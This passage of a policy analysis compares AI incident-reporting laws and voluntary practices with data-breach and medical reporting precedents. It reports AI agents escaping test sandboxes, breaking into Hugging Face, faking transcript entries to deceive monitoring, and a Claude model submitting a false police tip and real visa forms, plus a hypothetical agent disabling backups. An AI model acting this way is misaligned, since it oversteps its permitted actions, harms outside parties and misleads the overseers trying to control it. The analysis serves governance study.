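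Neither duty does much to inform the public. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the two sets of reports go to different parts of the EU system and that nobody has a mandate to combine or publish them.

### The US federal government

No federal law requires AI developers in general to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models. Older laws cover some of the consequences, according to a Reuters explainer published by CNA in September 2026. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal information. A developer that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear obligation to tell anyone if none of these laws applies.

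In October 2026, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies that it would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

It is unclear what would happen to a company that ignored the warning. A statement by officials does not create a legal duty, and the group discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the group's leaders, still has to build the system through which companies would report. Officials could perhaps use existing powers. For example, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misrepresents the safety of its products, but not disclosing a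 test is not always misrepresentation. Companies may comply anyway, because they have many reasons to stay on good terms with the government.

On 16 October, the National Security Agency (NSA), the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents. According to the National Law Review, the document contains two new definitions. A control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator has imposed. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

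These definitions depend on what the agent did, not on how many people it hurt. When the hospital's agent switched off the backup job, it probably caused a control incident, even if the hospital later recovered every file. But the agencies treat an action as instructed whether the instruction came from the operator or an adversary. If someone had hidden a command in a patient file telling the agent to disable backups, and the agent had obeyed, the agencies would not class this as primarily a control incident. They want to distinguish between agents that depart from their task and agents that attackers have hijacked.

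Under the practices, companies should notify every party whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including those that were not its final target. They should also share timelines and transcripts with incident responders there. After making any reports the law requires, companies should voluntarily send information about incidents and near misses to specialist centres at NIST and the NSA. The practices also include preserving model weights, logs and records of the agents' reasoning where investigators need them.

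| Regime | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Content | Penalty and publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Four categories, three of which require actual harm | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; another suitable authority for imminent danger | Four brief items | Up to $1 million; anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | Office in the Department of Financial Services; another suitable authority for imminent danger | Four brief items | Up to $1 million, then $3 million; anonymised annual summary from 2028 |
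| Illinois SB 315 | Closely follows California | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Four brief items | Civil penalties; annual report from 2029 |
| EU Article 55 and Code of Practice | Serious harm with no numerical minimum; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office | Chain of events, response and root cause | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; no duty to publish |
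| EU Article 73 | Serious harm involving a high-risk system | 2 to 15 days | National authorities | Details of the incident and its causes | Penalties under national law; no duty to publish |
| US federal practices | Control incidents and near misses | None | Affected parties; NIST and NSA centres | Unsanctioned actions and their explanation | None; voluntary |

### The Hugging Face breach under each regime

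California did not require OpenAI to report the breach. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

The incident fell outside most of the act's categories because they require harm that did not occur. OpenAI plainly lost control of its models, but nobody died or suffered a bodily injury. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, a behaviour included in the definition of catastrophic risk, but the harm was far below the threshold of 50 serious injuries or $1 billion of damage. They took code repositories, not the weights of a frontier model, and even the theft of weights would have counted only if it had led to an injury.

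Deception is harder to rule out. SB 53's exclusion for evaluations applies only to deception, and only if the evaluation was designed to elicit deception against the developer. ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking ability, not to find out whether agents would mislead OpenAI, so the exclusion probably does not apply. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exclusion too broadly when it explains the result partly by stating that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

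Whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report depends mainly on whether the agents used deceptive techniques to defeat its controls or monitoring, in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The faked transcript entries could count as deception, but the fakes that the outside researchers found were all small tests, and exploiting a flaw in a software package program is not obviously deceptive. SB 53 also does not specify how large an increase in risk is material.

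Snow gave his view roughly two weeks before those researchers published their account of the faked entries. His office may have known more than the public did, but its later explanation was general. A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The state's reading is defensible, though a court could disagree. OpenAI's leaders have since called for a stronger law.

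Such a breach probably wouldn't be reportable in New York or Illinois either once their laws apply, because they use the same or very similar categories. A shorter deadline would therefore make no difference. Even if the breach had been reportable, the states would have learned of it little sooner than the public. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on 20 July and told the public the next day. If the reporting period had started with that link, OpenAI would have had until 23 July to report under New York's rule and until 4 August under California's.

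OpenAI notified EU authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. This is unsurprising given the wording of the European rules. Hugging Face had to rebuild compromised machines, which might count as serious harm to property, and the act sets no billion-dollar minimum for such harm. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, is clearer because it sets a deadline for reporting cyberattacks related to a model, whether or not anyone was injured.

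OpenAI notified the authorities, but it may not have been required to. The AI Act generally excludes research and testing on a model before its release, and most of the agents ran on the unreleased research model. But some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. OpenAI may have decided that notifying was safer than arguing about the exclusion.

Under the federal definitions, the breach would clearly be a control incident. Some of the earlier events probably would be too, since agents were already reaching the internet in May when they should not have been. Had the voluntary practices existed then, they would have encouraged OpenAI to tell the government about that activity weeks before the agents attacked Hugging Face. They would also have recommended that OpenAI notify Hugging Face once it linked the attack to its agents, and notify JFrog and Modal's customer once it knew that the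 agents had exploited their systems.

SB 53 did not cover later disclosures of unauthorised access by Anthropic's and Meta's models either, according to Mission Local. It also did not cover a May incident, reported by Reuters, in which agents linked to OpenAI hijacked a German website.

### What the duties leave out

In September 2026, GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, made seven recommendations for closing the gaps that the breach exposed. Developers would have to report near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation or internal use. Sufficiently serious cases would require an independent investigation. Developers would also have to preserve specified data, make agents easier to trace to their source, and plan repairs for regulators to check. Lessons would be shared across the industry. GovAI also recommends testing legal protection for companies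 that report early and candidly.

Near misses are the largest gap in what authorities hear about. The takeover of OpenAI's package program, discovered on 5 July, involved the same weak point that the agents used again days later, but no American state law would have required a report of it unless it counted as dangerous deception. The EU's definition of a serious incident also mainly covers harm that has already occurred. Its Code covers near misses only as part of the report on a serious incident to which they may be connected.

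GovAI's recommendation on training, evaluation and internal use addresses a narrower problem. The state laws can cover incidents in these settings, and their reporting forms include a question about internal use. But such incidents usually go unreported because reporting is required only when there is injury or catastrophic damage, and a model that misbehaves inside the company rarely hurts anyone.

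Waiting for harm before reporting is a particular problem when the developer cannot see the harm. *Designing escalation criteria* gives the example of a developer that discovers someone has stolen its model's weights but cannot see what the thief does with them on other people's computers. The paper proposes allowing reports before harm occurs if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the danger and its result.

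The hospital's case has a similar weakness. The patient's injury might make the incident reportable in California, but SB 53 requires only the developer to report it, and the developer might never hear about the injury. The hospital and the vendor have no duty under the law to tell the developer. Companies' own monitoring will not always detect incidents either. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

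Small harms can also add up without becoming reportable. If the same agent corrupted records at 300 hospitals and caused $5 million of damage at each, the total would be $1.5 billion. But California's definition requires more than $1 billion from a single incident, and the developer could say that there were 300 incidents. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of California and the EU by Gomez and colleagues, which found that neither has a way to combine related incidents that each fall below the threshold.

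The state AI laws give victims no right to hear from the developer. Data-breach laws apply only if personal information was exposed, so they don't help the hospital, whose agent overwrote files without leaking them. The voluntary federal practices come closest to a notification duty because they recommend that developers contact affected organisations and share what they know. A hospital could make these practices binding by including them in its contract, but the patient has no contract in which to include them.

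The reporting rules also do not require an independent investigation of what went wrong. According to Mengesha and colleagues, reports in the EU trigger individual investigations, but GovAI points out that the rules do not require an external investigator. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI chose to admit outside researchers but limited them to an 18-day period beginning on 26 June, a month after its staff first noticed unusual activity. SB 53 would not necessarily have preserved the evidence for anyone else, because its five-year retention rule covers unredacted versions of the documents a developer publishes, not incident logs.

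An injured person also cannot sue a developer just for failing to report. New York's act expressly creates no private right of action and, according to BillTrack50, neither does Illinois's. In California, only the attorney general can seek the civil penalty. Employees can sue over retaliation for whistleblowing, but that right does not extend to the hospital or the patient.

These limits do not take away any claim the patient already had. Both California and New York preserve rights and remedies under existing law, so she could still sue for negligence. New York also preserves a developer's right to argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm. A developer that reports an incident there can therefore still argue that the vendor or the hospital caused the harm.

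### The number of reports

Neither California nor the EU AI Office appears to have published how many reports it has received. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a confidential portal for developers and the public but gives no figures. California's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, and the state's official list of these summaries, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed none filed as of August 2026. The EU's rules do not require an equivalent publication.

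The silence makes it hard to judge compliance. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Companies may have had nothing to report under such a narrow definition, or they may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that the incidents they had did not qualify. Singer and colleagues, who generally support the act's approach, conclude that California will need to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

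Public databases give a rough idea of how many incidents happen outside these systems. The AI Incident Database, which collects cases largely from news coverage, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Schwab and colleagues. Most would not meet California's definition. Mengesha and colleagues explain that a raw count depends on how harmful AI systems are, how widely people use them and how readily anyone reports a problem, so the increase is not a reliable measure of danger.

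California's first summary will present the same difficulty, and readers will not see the reports behind it. If it covers one or two incidents, or none, outsiders will struggle to tell whether little went wrong, the definition of an incident excluded most of what did, or companies failed to report incidents they should have.

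## Whether reporting prevents harm

Even with a full count of reports, outsiders could not tell whether reporting makes anyone safer. For reporting to help prevent a second incident, someone has to detect the first one, recognise that it matters and report it. Someone then has to investigate the cause, correct it and share the lesson with others who run the same risk.

### The steps from a report to prevention

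At the hospital, a failure at any of these steps could let the harm happen again. If nobody detects the changed allergy fields, doctors keep relying on them and the agent may run again the next night. A nurse might notice one wrong entry, take it for a typing error and correct it by hand. She would have detected the problem without recognising it, and nobody would check the other records. If the hospital works out what happened but tells no one, the vendor keeps selling the same agent.

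A report without an investigation can lead to the wrong repair. The vendor might learn that records changed overnight, but not that the agent had switched off the backup job to finish its work. It might then fix how files are merged, but leave the agent able to disable other safeguards that interfere with its work. An investigation is also of little use if the vendor ignores its findings. And if the vendor repairs one hospital's agent without telling its other customers, those customers' patients are still in danger.

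Small losses at each step add up. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six steps succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others. Only about 26% of incidents would produce a lesson that reached anyone else. The American state AI laws act mainly on one step, the reporting of incidents that people have recognised. If a law made people report all of those incidents, the figure would rise to about 33%.

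The order can also vary. An authority may need to warn other hospitals before anyone knows the cause, and the warning may lead those hospitals to find incidents of their own.

### Data-breach notification laws

The closest precedent is American data breach law, which required companies to disclose breaches long before most victims could get compensation for them. California passed the first such law, SB 1386, in 2002, and it took effect on 1 July 2003. A company had to tell Californians if it knew or reasonably believed that an unauthorised person had acquired certain personal information about them. The law covered names combined with details such as Social Security numbers, driving licence numbers or bank account numbers with their access codes. It set no deadline in days but required companies to give notice without unreasonable delay. Encrypted data was exempt, which gave companies a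 reason to encrypt their files.

The law soon had effects outside California. In February 2005, ChoicePoint, a company that bought and sold personal data, told about 35,000 Californians that it had sold their details to criminals posing as legitimate businesses. No other state required a notice, but after officials elsewhere protested, ChoicePoint notified roughly 110,000 more people. Other states then began passing similar laws, and Alabama became the fiftieth to do so in 2018.

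Data breach disclosure laws could reduce identity theft in two ways. People who receive a notice can replace their cards or freeze their credit, and companies that want to avoid sending notices can protect their data better. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti tested the combined effect in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), using consumer complaints of identity theft to the Federal Trade Commission between 2002 and 2009. Because states adopted their laws at different times, the researchers could compare changes in states that had just adopted one with changes in states that had not. They also controlled for lasting differences between states and for national trends. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

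This is probably the best evidence that a notification duty can prevent harm, but it is not very strong. An earlier version of the study, with fewer years of data, found no statistically significant effect. The data covers only thefts that people reported. A person who receives a notice may be more likely to discover a theft and report it, which would make the laws look less effective than they were. If a national company improves its security because of California's law, customers in states without a law benefit too, which shrinks the difference between states and also makes the laws look less effective. But the study could also overstate the effect, because economists have since shown that comparisons of this kind can mislead when states adopt a law at different times and its effects change over the years.

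For *Security Breach Notification Laws* (2007), the Samuelson Law, Technology & Public Policy Clinic at Berkeley interviewed a small number of chief security officers, who said breach notification laws had helped them win support for encryption and other safeguards. Ablon and colleagues surveyed American adults for *Consumer Attitudes Toward Data Breach Notifications and Loss of Personal Information* (2016). Among those who remembered receiving a breach notice, 62% had accepted an offer of free credit monitoring, but only 11% had stopped dealing with the company.

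AI incident notices may be harder to act on than data breach notices. Someone whose card number has leaked can cancel the card, and the bank already has a procedure for this. A hospital that learns its vendor's AI agent "may behave unexpectedly" has no equally obvious response, unless the notice also identifies the version to switch off or the fields to check.

### Lawsuits after the notices

Notices also told people that they might have a claim. Romanosky, Hoffman and Acquisti examined more than 230 federal lawsuits from 2000 to 2010 for *Empirical Analysis of Data Breach Litigation* (2014). A company's odds of being sued were 3.5 times higher when people had suffered financial harm, and six times lower when it had offered free credit monitoring. Defendants were more likely to settle when claimants alleged a financial loss.

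Many people who received notices could not point to such a loss. To sue in federal court, a claimant needs standing, which requires a concrete injury that she can trace to the defendant. Criminals may leave stolen data unused for years. Someone who does suffer fraud may be unable to prove which breach caused it, if several companies had lost her Social Security number.

Federal appeals courts disagreed about whether a risk of future fraud was enough to let people sue over a data breach. In *Reilly v. Ceridian* (2011), the judges dismissed a claim over payroll data because nobody had yet misused it. In *Remijas v. Neiman Marcus* (2015), another court let a department store's customers continue their lawsuit after hackers exposed about 350,000 cards, of which criminals had already used about 9,200. The judges also took the store's offer of credit monitoring as a sign that the danger was real.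 In *Beck v. McDonald* (2017), a different court refused to make that inference, partly because it would discourage companies from offering help. The Supreme Court decided in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a case about inaccurate credit files, that a risk of future harm does not by itself let someone sue for damages in federal court.

Claimants who had standing could still lose. In *Pisciotta v. Old National Bancorp* (2007), bank customers wanted the bank to pay for credit monitoring after a breach. Indiana's notification law required companies to disclose breaches and left enforcement to the state's attorney general. The court thought that legislators would have written a duty to compensate customers into the law if they had wanted one, and it rejected the claim. The notification duty thus counted against the customers. The court's argument would be weaker under California's and New York's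 AI laws, because both expressly preserve existing remedies.

California eventually removed the need to prove a loss. Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, which took effect on 1 January 2020, a consumer whose data was stolen in a breach could claim between $100 and $750 per incident, or her actual loss if that was higher. The state has since raised the amounts for inflation. At the original minimum, a breach affecting 100,000 people would come to $10 million. The consumer must still show that the theft resulted from the company's failure to maintain reasonable security, so the rule resembles negligence more than strict liability.

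Californians therefore received notices for more than 16 years before they could claim these fixed sums. The notices probably made the problem harder to ignore, but the immediate reason legislators passed the privacy act in 2018 was to persuade campaigners to withdraw a similar proposal from the ballot. Without that pressure, Californians might have waited longer.

Fixed damages could suit AI incidents that cause small or uncertain losses to many people, such as the exposure of thousands of patient files. They would help the patient with the lasting injury much less, because that patient's losses are far above $750.

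### Under-reporting in hospitals

Data-breach laws cover events that are usually easy to recognise once someone finds them. Medicine is a better guide to incidents that staff may see but not recognise as incidents.

The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services estimated that hospitals' incident reporting systems had captured 14% of the events in which care harmed Medicare patients (*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, 2012). Reviewers had used the records of a sample of patients who left hospital in October 2008 to identify these events. The inspector general's office then asked the hospitals whether their reporting systems contained each one.

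The low figure seems to have had more to do with staff not recognizing events as reportable than with fear of blame. About 62% of all the events were of a kind that staff did not think they had to report, and roughly another 25% were of a kind they usually reported but had missed that time. Protections for people who report, such as aviation's confidential reporting system, can do little about events that nobody thinks of as reportable.

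The inspector general's office followed up 40 reported events, of which 28 led to an investigation and five to a change in hospital policy. Combined with the 14% reporting rate, this suggests that about 2% of harmful events led to a policy change. The estimate is rough because the sample is small, and some events would not have justified a policy change.

The inspector general's office reported in 2025 that hospitals had failed to capture half of the harmful events among patients treated in October 2018. The earlier study had found 86%, though differences between the studies could explain some of the improvement. Hospitals investigated few of the events they captured, and made improvements after even fewer.

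Other researchers have found similar gaps. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% of reactions went unreported. Classen and colleagues (2011) compared ways of finding harm in 795 patient records from three hospitals. Reviewers using one method, the Global Trigger Tool, scanned each chart for clues, such as an order for an antidote, and then read the surrounding entries. They found 354 harmful events, while the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had recorded four.

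An AI developer can search for incidents in much the same way, and probably more cheaply, because it can use software to search its agents' transcripts for signs that an agent reached the internet or tried to get around a restriction. Staff may still fail to recognize an incident, as OpenAI's staff did when they dismissed the alert of 27 June.

### Cruise's incomplete report

A company can detect an incident at once, recognise how serious it is and report it on time, but still leave the authority without the most important fact. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked but hit her. Its software mistook the crash for a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

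A federal order required Cruise to report the crash within a day and update its report after ten days. Its reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration omitted the dragging. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. Staff had tried to show officials the video without pointing out what it contained, and connection problems had interrupted the playback. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, and did not conclude that staff had set out to deceive anyone.

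California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned about the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had shown the department the whole video ten days earlier. On 24 October, the department suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a human driver, because it considered the cars unsafe and thought Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Two days later, Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide. In November, it recalled 950 vehicles to change how the software responded to a crash.

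The dragging was the part of the incident that pointed to a correctable fault. From the original reports alone, an engineer at another company could have concluded that a human driver had caused the accident and that the taxi had done what it could. Regulators found the problem because there was a video and they could compare information with another agency; the one-day deadline did not help them find it.

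The fines were small for a company of Cruise's size. In 2024, it agreed to pay $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission, $1.5 million to the federal safety regulator, and $500,000 to settle a criminal charge of filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. Losing its permits cost Cruise much more, because it could no longer carry passengers in driverless cars. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The incomplete reports were only one reason, since the taxis were also expensive to run and the crash had damaged public trust.

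Cruise is an imperfect comparison for AI because frontier developers do not need a permit to train or sell a model in the United States. A state that receives a misleading report therefore has no permit to suspend. It can seek a penalty, but California would first have to discover the omission, and it has no express power to demand the logs.

### The false tip and the visa forms

Unlike Cruise, Anthropic did not know for a long time about the two incidents it disclosed on 9 October 2026. On 18 July, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages, including a site where Philadelphia's police collect information about unsolved murders. *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the model filled in the site's form as if it might know something about a case. According to NDTV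 Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*, it claimed to have seen someone matching the description in the area and left the name and contact fields blank. The site marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it.

Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic did not know about the tip for the first 72 of the 81 days before it told the police.

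The police could not have found the cause themselves, because nothing in the tip they had in their records all along identified an AI model. Anthropic had the transcript from the first day, but nobody had looked for this kind of behaviour in it. If the spam filter had failed, detectives might have spent weeks looking for a person who did not exist, and the notice in October would have come too late to prevent that.

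In the other incident, models submitted 20 visa applications through the US State Department's website. The applications were incomplete, so the department did not process them. Anthropic described a model that was supposed to fill in a practice version of a government form, could not use it, and submitted the real one. Anthropic did not name the agency, but *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) identifies this as the visa incident.

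Reports differ on when an Anthropic model submitted 20 US visa forms. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) cites a State Department official who said it submitted 19 in August 2025 and one in May 2026. HuffPost's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates one to May 2026 and 19 to August 2026. The White House said Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, so most of the forms went unnoticed for either one to two months or more than a year. Anthropic told the government on 8 or 9 October, at most about two weeks after the discovery.

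The tip was harder to recognize as a control incident than the visa forms were. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the company as saying that these instructions "did not rule out form submissions". Anthropic could therefore argue that the tip was not a control incident under the voluntary federal practices, because no rule had forbidden it. Hoefer thinks the visa forms look much more like a control incident, since the model left the practice environment and entered a real government process. But the police had more reason to worry about the tip, because it accused an imaginary person in a murder case.

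The company acted quickly once it knew. It ended the test behind the tip and added a validation step for later tests. It then cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably detects such behaviour, HuffPost reports. It also built automated detectors, which it says blocked the known behaviours in new tests, according to PJ Media. These measures would probably prevent a repeat of the same incidents inside Anthropic. But nobody outside the company appears to have checked them, and a detector that catches known behaviours may miss new ones.

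Anthropic told outsiders less than it told the agencies. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the company did not name the affected organisations in its report, at the request of some of them. The company also wanted to avoid exposing weaknesses in their websites, according to *Mô hình AI của Anthropic vượt giới hạn, gửi biểu mẫu*, an article on the Vietnamese site 24h. Anthropic also did not publish the number of incidents. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety organisation Nightingale Collective, told reporters that Anthropic should investigate the causes more deeply. Other developers can still learn from the general pattern, but they cannot tell how often it occurred.

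### How one disclosure led to others

The best evidence that disclosure helps AI companies find problems comes from the events that led to the October report. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, after finding signs that Claude might have reached the internet. A week later it disclosed three break-ins, the earliest from April. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes the same pattern across the industry, where developers quickly identified incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed before.

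Anthropic's first search scanned about 141,000 transcripts but missed a separate batch, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. That batch contained a January 2026 break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August while gathering material for METR, the outside evaluator that had also studied the Hugging Face breach. The outside investigation thus helped uncover an incident before METR had reached any conclusions, because Anthropic had to assemble its records.

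Anthropic agreed to give METR access, initially for eight weeks, to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who could share confidential information. Anthropic's own analysis had already found two recurring problems. Claude tended to dismiss evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Such findings are more useful to other developers than a list of dates, because developers can test their own models for both tendencies.

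Anthropic first searched its cyber evaluations. It later widened the search to any test in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found the lower-severity cases it disclosed in October. Starting with the cyber evaluations is defensible, since a break-in is more urgent than a false form, and it explains part of the police department's wait.

State reporting laws played little part in this. California had not required OpenAI to report the breach. If OpenAI had sent a confidential report to the Office of Emergency Services and published nothing, Anthropic might not have heard about it in July. The two-day gap makes it likely, though not certain, that OpenAI's disclosure caused Anthropic's review, but Anthropic might still have found its incidents in time without it.

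### What a deadline can change

Because filing deadlines generally run from discovery, they can shorten the delay after that point but not the time before it.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When others learned | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber data breach | Autumn 2016 | November 2016 | November 2017 | After discovery |
| Cruise crash | 2 October 2023 | By the next day | Incomplete report within days; full video by 13 October, on the state's account | After discovery |
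| Hugging Face breach | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July, when OpenAI linked it to its agents | 21 July | Before discovery |
| False police tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | 7 October | Before discovery |
| Visa forms | May and August; accounts differ on the year | Late September 2026 | 8 or 9 October | Before discovery |

Reporting deadlines are most useful in cases like Uber's. Hackers took data on 57 million of its passengers and drivers, and the company kept the theft secret for a year after learning about it. In 2018 it paid $148 million to settle claims by all 50 states and the District of Columbia. A fixed deadline would have left it less room to claim it was still deciding what to do.

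Neither New York's nor California's law covers the false tip, because it injured nobody. If they did, New York's 72-hour limit would have required a report by 1 October, and California's 15-day limit would have ended on 13 October, after Anthropic had already told the police. Even if Anthropic had called the police within a minute of finding the tip, the police would still have waited 72 days instead of 81. Immediate disclosure, which the Super Intelligence Force demands, would not have shortened those 72 days either, because Anthropic had not yet found the tip.

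A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident can also discourage it from searching for incidents. Anthropic scanned its transcripts and found incidents that it then had to explain to the police, the White House and the public. A rival that never looked would have had nothing to report, and its record would have seemed cleaner. Matias and Zhang think that New York's law already gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. They recommend making reports cheaper to file and setting standards for their content.

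A developer would miss some incidents however hard it looked. When people run an open-weight model on their own computers, its developer has no transcripts to search. Matias and Zhang would therefore extend reporting to the other companies in the supply chain, which in the hospital's case would include the vendor and perhaps the hospital. They also warn that some training methods can reward a model for misleading testers and investigators, so a company that searches its transcripts might still be deceived. The entries that OpenAI's agents faked in July are an early example.

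A law could address the earlier delay by starting the reporting period before the company actually knows about an incident. Federal rules on medical privacy treat a breach as discovered on the first day that an organisation knew about it or would have known with reasonable diligence. If an AI law used the same test, a developer could not extend its deadline by leaving its transcripts unread. The law would probably also need to require developers to keep their transcripts, since a company that deletes them has nothing to search.

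Regulators would then have to decide what reasonable diligence means for an AI developer. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and still missed a batch containing a break-in. It looked for intrusions first and false forms later. Some regulators might call that a careful search, while others might say that a company should know within days when its model contacts the police. Courts ask a similar question in negligence cases, and experts who disagree about how much care a developer owes would probably also disagree about when its reporting period should begin.

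## Whether reporting can replace the incentive that liability gives

Reporting deadlines apply only after something has gone wrong, whereas liability is also meant to encourage care beforehand. A reporting duty could replace liability only if it gave developers a similar reason to take care, or prevented harm in some other way.

### Shavell's comparison of liability and regulation

The standard economic comparison comes from *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), in which Shavell, a Harvard professor of law and economics, compares liability with rules that set how much care companies must take. He thinks the choice depends on four things: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm it might cause, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

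Liability lets the company decide what precautions to take, which is an advantage when the company understands its activity better than officials do. It works less well when the company could cause more harm than it can pay for, or when victims cannot trace the harm to its source. Liability costs less to administer than regulation, because courts act only after harm has occurred, while regulators must also check companies that never hurt anyone.

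Frontier AI developers know much more about their models than officials do, which favours liability. But developers might cause harm that they could not pay for or that nobody could trace to them, which favours regulation.

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, shows why combining liability with regulation is often best. In his numerical example, companies could each cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, and the regulator cannot tell which are more dangerous. If each company has $80,000 and victims sue 90% of the time, liability works better than a uniform safety standard. Combining liability with a lower standard than would be used alone works best, because the prospect of paying damages makes the more dangerous companies do more than the standard requires. If each company has only $60,000 and victims sue half the time, the standard works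 better than liability, and adding liability to it achieves nothing.

Shavell argues that regulation can do what liability does, but this does not show that a reporting duty can, because a reporting duty does not tell a company how much care to take and so is not regulation in his sense. Reports could still help with two of his four factors by giving officials some of the developer's knowledge and making it harder for the developer to escape a claim. They cannot make a developer able to pay for a harm larger than its assets.

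### A numerical example

Suppose a developer's model could cause $1 billion of harm, and a $6 million precaution would cut the probability of that harm from 2% to 1%. Expected harm would fall from $20 million to $10 million. This would save society more than the precaution costs, so the developer ought to take it.

The developer, however, compares the cost with the fall in its own expected payments. It will take the precaution if:

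cost of care < fall in probability × loss × q

Here q is the chance that a claim succeeds after harm occurs. The formula assumes that the developer is liable even if it took the precaution, as it would be under strict liability.

| Situation | Developer's saving from the precaution | Does it take care? | Average payment to victims after a harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability, with q at 0.2 | $2 million | No | $200 million |
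| Liability, with reporting that raises q to 0.7 | $7 million | Yes | $700 million |
| The same, but the developer has only $300 million | $2.1 million | No | $210 million |
| Reporting alone, with a $100 million loss of reputation | $1 million | No | Nothing |
| Reporting alone, with official sanctions that cost $700 million | $7 million | Yes | Nothing |

Reporting makes a large difference in the second row because it makes claims more likely to succeed. Without liability, there are no claims, and the developer can lose only its reputation. The damage to its reputation would have to reach $600 million before the precaution was worth its cost.

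A rise in q from 0.2 to 0.7 is also probably more than existing reporting laws achieve. California's brief, confidential report does not go to the victim, so it may hardly change the chance of a successful claim. A notice that told the victim which model was involved would probably raise that chance more.

### Whether the developer would report

If reporting makes claims more likely to succeed, the developer has a reason not to report. Once the $1 billion harm has happened, a report that raises q, the probability that a claim succeeds, from 0.2 to 0.7 adds $500 million to the developer's expected liability, while SB 53's penalty for failing to report is at most $1 million per violation.

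Staying silent is still risky, because an employee or an investigator might reveal the facts. Suppose that discovery would also raise q to 0.7, and that the developer would then owe the $1 million penalty. Reporting would be cheaper only if the chance of discovery were above about 99.8%. If the chance were 90%, the penalty would have to be about $56 million to make reporting worthwhile, and at 50% it would have to be $500 million.

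A developer that plans to stay silent also has less reason to take care. It would take the $6 million precaution only if it thought the facts had at least about an 80% chance of becoming known even if it didn't report them.

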